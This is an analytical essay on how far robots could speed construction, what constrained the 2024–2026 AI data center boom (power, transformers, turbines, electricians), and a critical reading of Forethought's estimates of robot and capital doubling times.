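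Pile driving has also moved beyond trials. Built Robotics had used its robots on five of the American solar builder Blattner's projects by September 2025, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025). Austrade's *Built Robotics receives million-dollar funding for Australian robotics project* says prototypes could cut piling time by 82 percent and labor cost by 88 percent. These figures are sometimes quoted, but they describe potential savings, not results.

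Investment continues in both countries. In October 2026 ARENA offered Luminous and Built Robotics up to A$32.3 million (*Australian-made PV installation and piling robots moving towards commercial-scale production*, 2026). A month later a developer was using Terabase's automated Terafab system on part of a 457-megawatt project in Texas (*Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project*, 2026). But faster panel installation brings a solar farm into service sooner only if the piles are ready in time and electricians can keep up with the wiring.

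### Drilling, marking and inspection

Indoors, robots mostly prepare work for people or check it afterwards. Hilti, a maker of construction tools, sells a robot that drills holes in ceilings from a digital plan of the building. A worker moves it from room to room, and others insert the anchors and hang the pipes and cable trays. Dusty Robotics makes a small robot that prints the positions of walls and equipment on the floor. Contractors pay for both kinds of robot, but crews still do most of the installation by hand.

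In the ministry's dam cases, one operator can run several drilling machines from a distance, but only to a depth of about five meters. Beyond that, somebody has to add drill rods by hand. Remote control worked better for grouting, in which crews pump cement into cracks in the rock below a dam. One skilled person in a central room could manage about five sets of equipment at different sites, so robots can relieve a shortage of skill without being fully autonomous. In a two-month trial at another dam, work per person rose about 1.5-fold.

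Inspection robots are more developed than repair robots. Four-legged machines such as Boston Dynamics' Spot and ANYbotics' ANYmal walk regular routes through industrial plants, reading gauges and looking for leaks or overheating parts. They can do this every night with no one present. Rough ground still stops some of them, as it did a robot dog that a Japanese contractor sent to inspect a survey tunnel. A person normally repairs the faults these robots find. The repairs that robots do make tend to be ones repeated many times in the same way. For example, a robot called CISBOT travels through cast-iron gas mains and injects sealant into one joint after another.

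Faster repair is worth less than it may seem. Suppose a machine breaks down after every 100 hours of running, then waits eight hours for a technician who needs two hours to fix it. It runs 100 hours out of every 110, or 91 percent of the time. A repair robot that is always nearby would raise this to 98 percent, increasing output by about 8 percent. But if the repair needs a part that takes three days to arrive, the technician gets there before the part does, and a robot would not shorten the downtime.

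### Why wiring and fitting are harder

Outdoor machines can usually correct their mistakes. If a bulldozer leaves a ridge of gravel, it can go over the same strip again. An error of two centimeters hardly matters in that work, but it would make a robot plugging in a cable miss the socket.

Even a much smaller error can cause damage, because the robot's hand touches something that doesn't give way. The force grows with the misalignment:

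F = k × x

Here k is the combined stiffness of the arm and the part, and x is the distance by which they are misaligned. If the stiffness is 100 newtons per millimeter, an error of two millimeters produces 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram load and enough to bend the pins of a connector. Engineers can make the arm less stiff, but it then becomes harder to position accurately. People solve the problem by feel, wiggling the plug until it slides in and noticing when a thread has started crooked. Cables make the task harder still because they bend differently each time someone picks them up.

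Building sites also vary much more than a dam surface. In a half-finished factory, a pipe may run ten centimeters from its position on the drawing, a duct may block the way, and another crew may have left a ladder in the corridor. Satellite positioning rarely works indoors, and even at Naruse the machines could not cover places with weak reception. Much smaller changes have caused trouble for solar robots. Hegeman says that adapting one to a new panel model could once have meant years of development, although data from earlier installations now make this much quicker.

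Reliability matters more in wiring because mistakes are hard to see. Suppose a factory has 20,000 electrical connections. If a robot gets 99 percent of them right, it leaves 200 faults, which may show up only when the plant starts. If a technician needs two hours to find and fix each one, the repairs take 400 hours. At a success rate of 90 percent, they would take 4,000 hours, or about two years for one person. A robot that tests each connection as it goes would avoid much of this work, so better testing may be as valuable as better dexterity.

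Fault-finding combines all these difficulties. When a motor doesn't start, the cause could be a loose wire, a failed sensor, a stuck valve or a software error. The technician has to decide what to test next, open a cabinet, probe the right terminals and interpret the result. AI models can already help with much of the reasoning from diagrams and error logs. A person following a model's instructions might need less training, which would ease a shortage of skilled technicians before robots could do the job alone.

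### General-purpose robots

Robots with two arms and versatile hands are the obvious candidates for the remaining work. So far their commercial work has mostly been moving objects. In 2025 humanoids from the American company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at a BMW plant in South Carolina. By Figure's count they placed more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours over 11 months, or about 72 parts an hour. Agility Robotics' Digit, a two-legged robot, began moving plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia in 2024 and had moved 100,000 by November 2025, fewer than 300 per working day. Both deployments were regular work rather than demonstrations, but each involved a narrow task in a place that people had arranged for it.

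Xiaomi's trial of nut-loading robots came closer to installation work. Each robot failed about once every 13 minutes. If a remote operator needed two minutes to correct each failure, one person could look after at most six robots, and fewer in practice because several might fail at once. Robots this unreliable could still help scarce workers get considerably more done, provided that the failures are easy to notice and correct from a distance.

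Learning from practice has improved robots' reliability. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a startup that develops AI models for robots, presented π*0.6, a model that learns from its own attempts and from human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the robots' output per hour and roughly halved their failures. The robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. They also assembled cardboard boxes for a factory.

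These results narrow the gap for repetitive handling of soft or awkward objects, long one of the hardest problems in robotics. They are weaker evidence about wiring a cabinet, where an undetected error does far more harm than a badly folded shirt. Going from one failure in ten attempts to one in a thousand means halving the failure rate between six and seven times. If each new generation of models halves it and a generation takes six months, this would take a little over three years. Progress could be faster if robots learn from large fleets, or slower if the last failures come from worn fingers and poor sensors rather than bad decisions.

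### How much sooner would the plant open?

Builders plan a project around its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must be finished before the next can start. Shortening a step brings the project's opening forward if the step is on this path, but otherwise the finished work just waits longer for the rest.

Take a factory whose owner orders the production equipment on the day that earthworks begin. The equipment takes 12 months to arrive. Meanwhile, the crews complete the building:

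- earthworks: 2 months
- forms and steel reinforcement for the foundations: 1 month
- concrete curing: 1 month
- structure: 3 months
- piping and wiring: 3 months

The building is ready after 10 months, but the equipment does not arrive until month 12. Installation then takes 4 months. Commissioning takes another 2 months, half of it hands-on work and half test runs, so the plant opens after 18 months.

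Now suppose robots halve all labor time on the site, while equipment delivery, curing and test runs take as long as before. The building is ready after 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5.5 months, then stands empty for 6.5 months until the equipment arrives. Installation takes 2 months and commissioning 1.5, so the plant opens after 15.5 months. The robots remove 7 months of labor from the schedule, but the plant opens only 2.5 months sooner, a saving of 14 percent. The whole saving comes from installation and commissioning, which robots are worst at today. If robots sped up only earthworks and structure, the opening date would not change.

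Concrete curing doesn't matter in this example, because the building is ready long before the equipment. The result depends mainly on the equipment's lead time:

| Equipment lead time | Opening with human crews | Opening with robots | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 months | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 15.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 18 months | 24 months | 21.5 months | 2.5 months |

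With a 12-month wait for equipment and a month of test runs after delivery, the plant could not open before month 13, even if robots did all the site work instantly.

In real projects, some owners order equipment before they have a site, and crews can install the first machines while others are still on their way. Labor and equipment delays can also make each other worse. Deloitte argues that a shortage of skilled trades early in a project can push back purchasing decisions, leaving less time to negotiate delivery dates. If robots let the owner place the order a month earlier, the plant could open a month earlier too. Even in a fast project, the later stages can take a large share of the schedule. Xiaomi's appliance factory in Wuhan needed five months from the start of equipment installation to production.

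The largest gain in the example comes from using robots at the equipment makers as well. If that cut the lead time from 12 months to 6, the plant would open after 9.5 months instead of 18. The size of the cut depends on how much of the wait comes from an indirect labor constraint.

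## The data center boom of 2024–2026

Since 2024, AI companies have been building data centers as fast as they can get the parts. Lack of money has rarely slowed them. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow within months. The boom is therefore a test of what limits industrial expansion when buyers will pay very high prices for speed.

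Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. By its count, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

Buildings and power supplies are growing more slowly than these figures suggest, because each generation of chips does more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with enough power for about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is second, with 946 megawatts. Only about 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could be wrong. For comparison, the city of San Diego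 uses about 800 megawatts on average.

The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If it is the largest data center then, the record for power capacity will have taken about 16 months to double. Another company could still build a larger one by then, since Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946 megawatts in less than 16 months.

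### The first Colossus site

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the first Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the stock market filing of the rocket company that bought xAI in 2026, gives the figure that made the project famous. xAI brought about 100,000 Nvidia chips online, drawing roughly 130 megawatts, in 122 days. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data center on an empty site.

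The starting date is less clear. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* counts the 122 days from the announcement to August 8, 2024, when Colossus went live. But the project became public on June 5, 64 days before it went live. A 122-day period ending on August 8 would have started in early April, a few weeks after xAI arrived in the city.

xAI also didn't start with an empty site. It converted a disused Electrolux appliance factory in an industrial park that already had a steel mill and a gas power plant. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, a fact sheet from the city's utility, lists a 20-inch water main with spare capacity, a 16-inch gas main and the factory's old electrical substation. Conversion saved xAI most of the work of earthmoving, foundations and structure, so the comparison with two years overstates how much faster its crews worked.

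Supplying the electricity took much longer than installing the computers. MLGW planned to raise the old substation's capacity to 50 megawatts by August 1, for $760,000, WREG reported. Even if MLGW met that date, the grid could supply less than half the power the first 100,000 chips needed. xAI made up the difference with gas-burning generators. More than a dozen were running when a reporter visited in September 2024, according to Michigan Public (2024).

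The site received its full 150 megawatts of grid power only on May 1, 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). That was almost nine months after Colossus went live and about 14 months after xAI arrived. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* concludes that power slowed the project, rather than computing, cooling or networking.

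Several steps had to happen before the grid could supply that much. MLGW requires an engineering study for any new load of 5 megawatts or more, to make sure the load won't harm existing customers (MLGW 2025). The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that generates the region's power, had to approve the request. Crews had to upgrade a transmission line and build a new substation, and xAI had to agree to use less power when the grid was strained. MLGW does not break down the 14 months by step, so it is unclear how much of that time was spent on construction.

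xAI has apparently never published how many people built Colossus. Early forecasts of 300 to 500 jobs referred to employment at the site and say little about the construction crews. By 2026 the company had almost 3,000 local employees, among them electricians and construction workers, according to an xAI post quoted in Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site*. That figure covers a much larger operation than the one xAI built in 2024.

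With unlimited skilled workers in April 2024, xAI could have installed the computers somewhat sooner, provided that Nvidia and the server makers also delivered them sooner. Three months later, Colossus would still have depended on how many generators xAI could rent. Over two years, extra workers could have finished the substation earlier, but the study and the board's approval would have taken just as long.

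### Colossus 2

xAI began work on a second site in Memphis in early 2025, again using an existing building. SpaceX gives 91 days for its first cluster of about 110,000 newer chips and 64 days for the next. Satellite images tell a slower story. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing to February 28, 2025. By September 8 the site had enough cooling for 200 megawatts, but its gas turbines were not fully connected. They appeared to be connected by October 19, almost eight months after work began. The 91 days therefore probably cover only the final fitting-out.

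Eight months is still fast compared with the roughly 15 months that similar projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. But xAI was only about twice as fast, a much smaller advantage than 91 days against two years.

Part of the advantage came from the choice of state. Musk said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in early 2026 that xAI had run into permit trouble in Tennessee, so it built its power plant a few miles away in Mississippi and ran high-voltage lines back across the border. xAI had bought a former power plant there, and Bisnow reports that turbines on that site could run for a year without a permit. More workers could have built the lines faster, but they would not have solved the permit problem that made the lines necessary.

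Musk also explained why a data center needs much more generating capacity than its chips consume. Cooling on the hottest days can add 40 percent, and a plant needs another 20 to 25 percent to cover generators that are out of service for repairs. He put the total at roughly 300 megawatts for every 110,000 of the newest chips, whose servers draw 220 megawatts by SpaceX's figures.

### What buyers are waiting for

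A long lead time can come from a queue, slow physical work, paperwork or a supplier that hesitates to expand. Robots would help with only some of these causes.

| Input | Wait | Main causes | Would unlimited skilled labor raise supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | About 2.5 years on average | Queue; steel mills at capacity; slow construction of new factories | Probably within two years |
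| Gas turbines | Up to five years | Queue, apparently for cast blades | Possibly within two years |
| Grid connection | About 14 months for Colossus's first 150 megawatts | Studies, approvals, a new substation | Partly within two years |
| Memory and advanced chips | Several years for a new plant | Existing plants already run day and night | Little within two years |
| Electricians | Four or five years of training | Too few trained people | Yes, within three months |

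### Transformers

Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and every data center needs them to use power from a high-voltage line. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub newsletter, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that found an average wait of 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for the largest, which connect power plants to the grid. A data center takes about two years to build, so a transformer ordered on the first day of construction would arrive after the building was finished. Other estimates range from 18 months to four years, partly because they cover transformers of different sizes.

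Most of this wait is time spent in a queue. Between 2019 and 2025, demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose 274 percent and demand for substation transformers rose 116 percent, according to Wood Mackenzie data cited in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026). Prices rose about 80 percent in five years. Dunlop, a company president, also reports that the mills making the special steel for transformer cores are at capacity.

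Higher prices have persuaded manufacturers to expand, but their new factories will also take years. Hitachi Energy plans to start building a $528 million transformer plant in Mississippi in late 2026 and begin production in 2029 (Kowalski, 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). The shortage may worsen before then, as Johns Hopkins University researchers expect supply to fall well behind demand as early as 2027 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Data centers could account for up to two thirds of the gap, and a trade disruption would raise the shortfall to 25 percent (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*).

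The transformer shortage seems to be partly an indirect labor constraint. Workers still wind much of the copper in a large transformer by hand, and it takes years to become good at it. Extra winders would raise output within three months only at factories with idle equipment and enough steel. Given two years, extra skilled workers could also help build new factories and expand the steel mills. How much time they would save depends on how long those projects spend waiting for their own machinery.

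xAI got its first new substation in about 14 months, less than half the average wait for a large transformer in 2026. It must have found smaller units, spare ones or a place near the front of somebody's queue.

### Gas turbines

Many developers have tried to avoid the grid by generating their own power, which moved the shortage to gas turbines. GE Vernova, one of the few companies that make large turbines, had 62 gigawatts of orders and reserved production slots in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova 2025). By July 2026, its backlog was 116 gigawatts and it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

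A turbine takes far less than five years to build. Most of the wait is for manufacturers to fill earlier orders, and the part that takes longest to get limits how fast they can do that. Musk says the bottleneck is the blades and vanes, which have to survive extreme heat and which only three casting companies in the world make. He says everything else for a turbine is available 12 to 18 months sooner. Musk is promoting data centers in space, which gives him a reason to stress the limits on Earth, but he is also a large buyer of turbines.

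This is an indirect labor constraint if the foundries are short of people who can cast these parts, but not if they already run their furnaces continuously. GE Vernova has needed both people and equipment to increase output. Utility Dive reported in 2025 that the company had added hundreds of manufacturing employees and machines.

Suppliers also have reason to be careful about adding capacity. A boom in American gas power plants collapsed in the early 2000s and left turbine makers with far more capacity than they could use. Some of today's orders are speculative. Chevron ordered seven large turbines roughly two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity, according to Global Data Center Hub. If many buyers reserve turbines before they have a customer, they will eventually take fewer than the backlog of 116 gigawatts implies. A turbine maker that fears idle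 factories in 2032 has the same problem Alcoa had before Pearl Harbor, and guaranteed orders would do more to solve it than free labor would.

### Chips and memory

Despite shortages, chip supply has grown much faster than the supply of power equipment. Musk told Cheeky Pint that chip output was growing almost exponentially while electricity output outside China was nearly flat. He also said that existing chip factories, which all depend on machines from about five companies, could not make enough chips for his plans. Chip factories already run around the clock, so extra operators would add little. Over two years, skilled workers could help most at the machine makers and their suppliers.

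Memory chips are in short supply partly because their makers cut investment sharply in 2023, after a glut had pushed prices down, and demand from AI then grew rapidly. In October 2025 the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix reported that customers had already claimed its entire output for 2026. Its American competitor Micron began building a plant in Idaho in 2023 and did not expect the first output until mid-2027. More construction workers might have shortened those three and a half years, but would not have given memory makers a reason to start earlier, during the glut.

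### Electricians

The shortage of electricians is the clearest direct labor constraint on the boom. Electricians were the hardest craft workers to find in the 2026 contractors' survey, but the survey covered all construction and doesn't show how badly the shortage affects data centers.

Data center developers can usually outbid other builders because construction is a small part of their spending. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the filing listed the construction cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters as $2.7 million per megawatt. For 430 megawatts, that comes to about $1.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates the total cost at that stage, including chips, at $18.6 billion, so construction made up about 6 percent.

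The industry's usual construction cost is about four times as high, which would bring the share to roughly a fifth. If a third of that goes to wages, doubling every worker's pay would raise the total cost of the data center by about 7 percent. A developer can afford this, but a school district or a housing builder often cannot. A data center that opens on time may therefore have only moved the shortage of electricians to other building sites.

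Robots that could do wiring would help all these builders. For now, contractors can prefabricate electrical rooms in factories, where each electrician gets more done, but someone still has to connect the rooms on site.

### What speed costs

The same draft and the final filing show why companies pay so much to avoid waiting. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, Morningstar reports. One month of that revenue exceeds the cost of building both clusters. The power equipment at the first Colossus site was cheap by comparison. xAI spent $35 million on the new substation, $24 million of which the utility planned to pay back, and hundreds of millions of dollars on more than 240 large batteries.

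Buying power equipment for a single site is much easier than buying it for the whole industry. In January 2025 the head of MLGW warned that xAI's planned expansion to a million chips might be impossible without new infrastructure (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed sites planned to build and run their own off-grid power supplies. They would all need turbines, solar panels or batteries, and each developer that orders turbines lengthens the queue for the others.

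Utilities now have to bid for transformers against data center developers who pay extra for fast delivery. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Newsweek that households end up paying this premium through their electricity bills. American households paid an average of 18.19 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first eight months of 2026, up 7 percent from a year earlier, though transformer prices are only one cause of the increase.

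In Memphis, xAI's generators ran near historically Black neighborhoods with high rates of asthma, and environmental and civil-rights groups challenged them under the Clean Air Act. The county had not required permits for generators that stayed in one place for less than a year. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that large gas turbines need permits even for temporary use, according to the encyclopedia article *Colossus (supercomputer)*. A company repeating what xAI did in 2024 would now have to apply for a permit before it could switch on its turbines.

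## Forethought's estimate of robot doubling times

If robots did all the work at the companies that make transformers and turbines, and at all their suppliers, the whole supply chain might expand much faster than it has in the data center boom. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) made an early attempt to estimate how fast. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, and call it a rough research note.

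Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. AI first directs human workers, which raises physical output about tenfold. Robots and automated factories then replace the workers and build more robots and factories, at first doubling about once a year. Finally, microscopic machines build copies of themselves in days or weeks. They think these stages will start after AI has taken over much mental work, because there is more data on that work and it doesn't involve physical equipment.

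### AI-directed human labor

In the first stage, workers wear phones or other sensors, and AI watches what they do and gives them advice. It also improves how factories run and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

- Average workers come close to the best workers, who produce 1.5 to 2 times as much in the same firm (a factor of 2).
- Average firms come close to top firms (a factor of 3).
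- Office workers whose jobs AI has taken switch to manual work (a factor of 2).

The product is 12, which they round to ten. They treat it as a one-time gain, since people can only work so efficiently.

Top firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts part of the same gain twice. Doubling the number of manual workers is more plausible in rich countries than worldwide, where manual workers far outnumber office workers.

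The calculation also assumes that more and better workers raise output proportionally, even if they have no more machines. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, with machines and labor both at 100, output was 50. If workers become twice as productive and twice as numerous, labor rises to 400 but output only to 80. If better organization then triples the productivity of both workers and machines, output reaches 240, 4.8 times its starting level. Even that increase requires suppliers to deliver far more steel and parts.

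Wartime experience supports large gains in some plants, such as Boeing's, but not in manufacturing as a whole, where factories kept waiting for materials. AI direction could quickly help plants where machines stand idle for lack of skilled workers, but it would do much less for a plant waiting for castings.

### How fast capital could reproduce itself

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. One compares the value of the capital in American manufacturing with the sector's annual value added, which is what factories produce in a year minus what they buy from other firms. A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion in new factories and machines each year could replace itself in a year.

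Citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, they give capital of $5.4 billion and value added of $2.6 billion for 2022. Both figures should be in trillions, because manufacturing makes up about a tenth of an American economy that was then worth roughly $26 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio:

5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

Capital divided by yearly value added gives the payback time, the time capital needs to produce its own value. The doubling time is shorter if factories reinvest continuously, because new factories start producing before the old ones have paid for themselves. Capital then grows at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 per year and doubles in 0.693/0.48 = 1.4 years. The note's text calculates the ratio correctly, but its summary table inverts it and labels the result, 0.48, a doubling time when it is the yearly growth rate.

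But the estimate also leaves out wear and start-up delays, both of which lengthen the doubling time. If 8 percent of the capital wears out each year, the doubling time rises from 1.4 to 1.7 years. If new capital instead lasts forever but takes a year to start producing, the doubling time is about two years. Two years is therefore a reasonable starting point if factories reinvest everything. If they reinvested only a fifth, each doubling would take about five times as long.

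Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. They note that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but consider this a small factor because companies have built some very ambitious ones faster. Labor makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, and robots would not be entirely free. They expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this, although refineries, steel mills and chip factories already run around the clock. They also suggest that superhuman AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which lowers their estimate to "roughly 1 year or less".

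The step from two years to one depends entirely on that last factor. Davidson and Hadshar derive it from the same comparisons of workers and firms that they used for the tenfold gain. Those comparisons give a factor of six, which they reduce because building factories quickly is hard. But a firm can look productive because it has newer machines or a famous brand, and AI cannot spread those advantages through better management alone. China's smart factories raised efficiency by an average of 22 percent. Future AI could do much better, but doubling output from the same machines is a large gain to assume for every industry at once.

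### What dollars hide

Value added in dollars is also an imperfect guide to how much new capital factories could make. American manufacturing includes drug plants, breweries and oil refineries. A patented drug may bring in more each year than its factory cost, but that factory cannot make machine tools. To double the capital stock, the country would have to shift most of its industry to machinery and building materials, whose current prices reflect much smaller orders.

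Manufacturing also depends on mines, power stations and railways, which are not part of the $5.4 trillion. They would have to double too, and power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of output. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) reports that Binder's estimate from input-output tables, which accounts for what manufacturers buy from these industries, also gives a doubling time of roughly a year. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but the two are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with bringing the capital-to-output approach to their attention.

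### A robot that pays for itself

The other estimate starts from a deliberately unrealistic scenario in which humanoid robots that can do any manual job appear tomorrow. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would therefore pay for itself in five months. With continuous reinvestment, the number of robots would double in about 3.5 months (0.693 × 5).

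Forethought puts the cost of today's humanoids at $30,000 to $150,000, which would mean a payback time of six weeks to seven and a half months. But no robot at those prices can yet do everything a manual worker does.

Forethought considers a doubling time of five months too short, mainly because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Like Shulman, it calculates that the factory cost per robot rises about tenfold at a doubling time of one year. At two years the cost rises only fivefold, which Forethought judges the robots could cover.

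Their two years is actually cautious on this point. It would be right if the whole $100,000 were factory cost, but some of it pays for wages, materials and energy, which don't rise in the same way. Keeping their other numbers, the payback time depends on the factory's share of the price:

| Factory cost as a share of the robot's price | Payback time |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 months |
| 20 percent | 13 months |
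| 50 percent | 19 months |
| 100 percent | 24 months |

The share should include the factories that make the motors, bearings and steel, so it is larger than one calculated from a robot maker's own accounts.

Davidson and Hadshar also adjust for construction time. A new factory takes one to two years to build, and they write that doubling in five months would require building one in weeks, a fiftyfold speed-up. This seems too strict, because a factory built in two months would have three months left to produce robots. Even that would require building six to twelve times as fast as today. They conclude that both problems largely disappear at a doubling time of around two years, and they put the doubling time at one to two years.

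Davidson and Hadshar then bring the estimate down to a year or less by assuming that human mental work accounts for half the cost of making a robot and that AI would do it almost for free. Halving the cost shortens the payback time, but it doesn't halve the time needed to build a factory, which was one of the two reasons for the longer estimate. They give this method less weight than the first.

The calculation also assumes that a robot's work keeps its value as robots multiply. A welder earns a wage because somebody has already provided a workshop, a torch and steel. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, doubling labor alone, again starting with equal amounts of machines and labor, cuts the value of an additional worker by 56 percent. A robot that paid for itself in five months would then take 11 months. The fall is smaller if machines multiply along with the robots, so the growth of other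 capital matters as much as the robot's price.

Davidson and Hadshar also say the real transition might start faster, because people would help to build the robots and companies could convert existing factories. They point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, though these are single products rather than the whole capital stock. They report that the number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Their main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years".

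### Acceleration from learning curves

Davidson and Hadshar argue that if robots became twice as easy to make, they could multiply twice as fast. To estimate how soon this would happen, they collect figures on how many times production has to double before costs fall by half. It takes 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. The Liberty shipyards that cut labor hours by 15 percent per doubling needed just over four doublings to halve them. Davidson and Hadshar settle on an estimate of one to five doublings for robots.

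Forethought then estimates how many robots Earth could support. If robots used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids have ever been built, so reaching that number would take a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. The table starts from a one-year doubling time.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Doubling time after 30 doublings | Total time for 30 doublings |
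|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | About 10 years |
| 3 | 9 hours | About 6 years |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | About 2 years |

A robot cannot be built in 0.03 seconds, so at least the last row is far outside the range where learning curves apply. Davidson and Hadshar use these results only to argue that robots could reach doubling times of days or weeks before running out of energy. That argument only requires the curve to hold through most of the 30 doublings, but even this is much further than one can safely extrapolate.

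The figures behind the curves for the whole economy and for computer chips relate progress to research spending, not to the number of units made. Davidson and Hadshar apply them to robots by assuming that research doubles whenever the number of robots does. They also list ARK Invest's figure of one doubling for robots, but the investment firm does not provide the raw data.

Another problem is that humanoids are a newer product than most capital goods. Going from 100,000 to 100 million humanoids takes ten doublings, so their makers could learn a great deal in a few years. Steelmakers and machine tool builders have more than a century of production behind them, and the same robot boom might not double their cumulative output even once. Robots would then become much cheaper, but the cost of the factories that make them would hardly change. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge at the end of the note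 that any type of capital with a slower learning curve could hold back growth unless there is a substitute.

Lower costs don't always mean faster production. Thompson's work on the Liberty ships suggests that some apparent learning came from extra equipment and lower quality. AI might well learn more from each unit than people did, and all robots could share each lesson at once. If AI learned ten times as much per unit, that would equal a little over three extra doublings of experience. The acceleration would come sooner, but the learning curve would still flatten.

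### Fruit flies, rats and factories

Davidson and Hadshar base their fastest robot doubling time on biology. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to be a good model for machines that have to build a whole economy. Fruit flies, which have brains and can move around, grow from egg to adult in a week in warm conditions. A female can lay 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 in eight days if every egg survived, a doubling time of a little over a day. Rats, which Davidson and Hadshar consider a more conservative comparison, double in about six weeks.

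Davidson and Hadshar call days or weeks an upper bound on the speed, but the comparison with flies doesn't establish a bound in either direction. Evolution did not select for the fastest possible replicator, so a well-designed machine might beat a fly. But a fly makes only another fly, while a self-copying industry would have to make everything from ball bearings to power stations. Davidson and Hadshar also note that nobody can program flies to carry out arbitrary instructions.

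Animals also get many of the compounds they need ready-made. A fly larva eats yeast and fruit, which already contain the sugars and amino acids it needs, and only has to rearrange them. The equivalent for a factory would be finding steel, motors and circuit boards in its surroundings. Real factories depend on mines, smelters and refineries, which all have to multiply too.

Plants are a fairer comparison because they make their own food. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in two or three days using sunlight, air and dissolved minerals, so fast replication doesn't require ready-made food. But duckweed builds itself out of a few common elements at room temperature, and nobody knows how to make a general-purpose industry that way. The biological cases are good evidence that physics allows doubling times of days, but very weak evidence about how fast factories of steel and concrete could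 double.

Davidson returned to the subject with the philosopher Will MacAskill in January 2026, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They discussed the case for weekly doubling times and the limits that natural resources might impose. They also renamed the later stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". "Autonomous replicators" is a better name than "robot factories" because it includes all the machines that have to copy each other.

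### Feynman's machine shop

Carl Feynman, an engineer, estimated a much shorter doubling time with ordinary metalworking. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman 2024) proposes a metal box one meter on each side that contains a small two-armed robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools. The machine, which he calls an Autofac after a science fiction story, would weigh about 50 kilograms and could make custom metal parts for sale or build another Autofac.

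Feynman estimated from the weight and cost of ordinary machine tools that one machinist would need about a year to build a complete machine shop. He asked a professional machinist, who agreed, though Feynman calls this weak evidence. He then adjusted the year for a smaller shop (one fifth), a robot that never rests (one quarter) and its clumsiness (two):

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year, or about five weeks

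By Feynman's figures, a full-size shop weighs 6,250 kilograms and could make its own weight in machinery in six months, or about 240 kilograms a week. The Autofac, a fifth as long, wide and high, would copy itself faster because a cutting tool moving at the same speed crosses a part a fifth as long in a fifth of the time. But it would have only 1/125 of the weight and make about ten kilograms a week. Small shops produce more than a full-size one only in large numbers, since 125 of them weigh as much as one big shop and produce five times as much.

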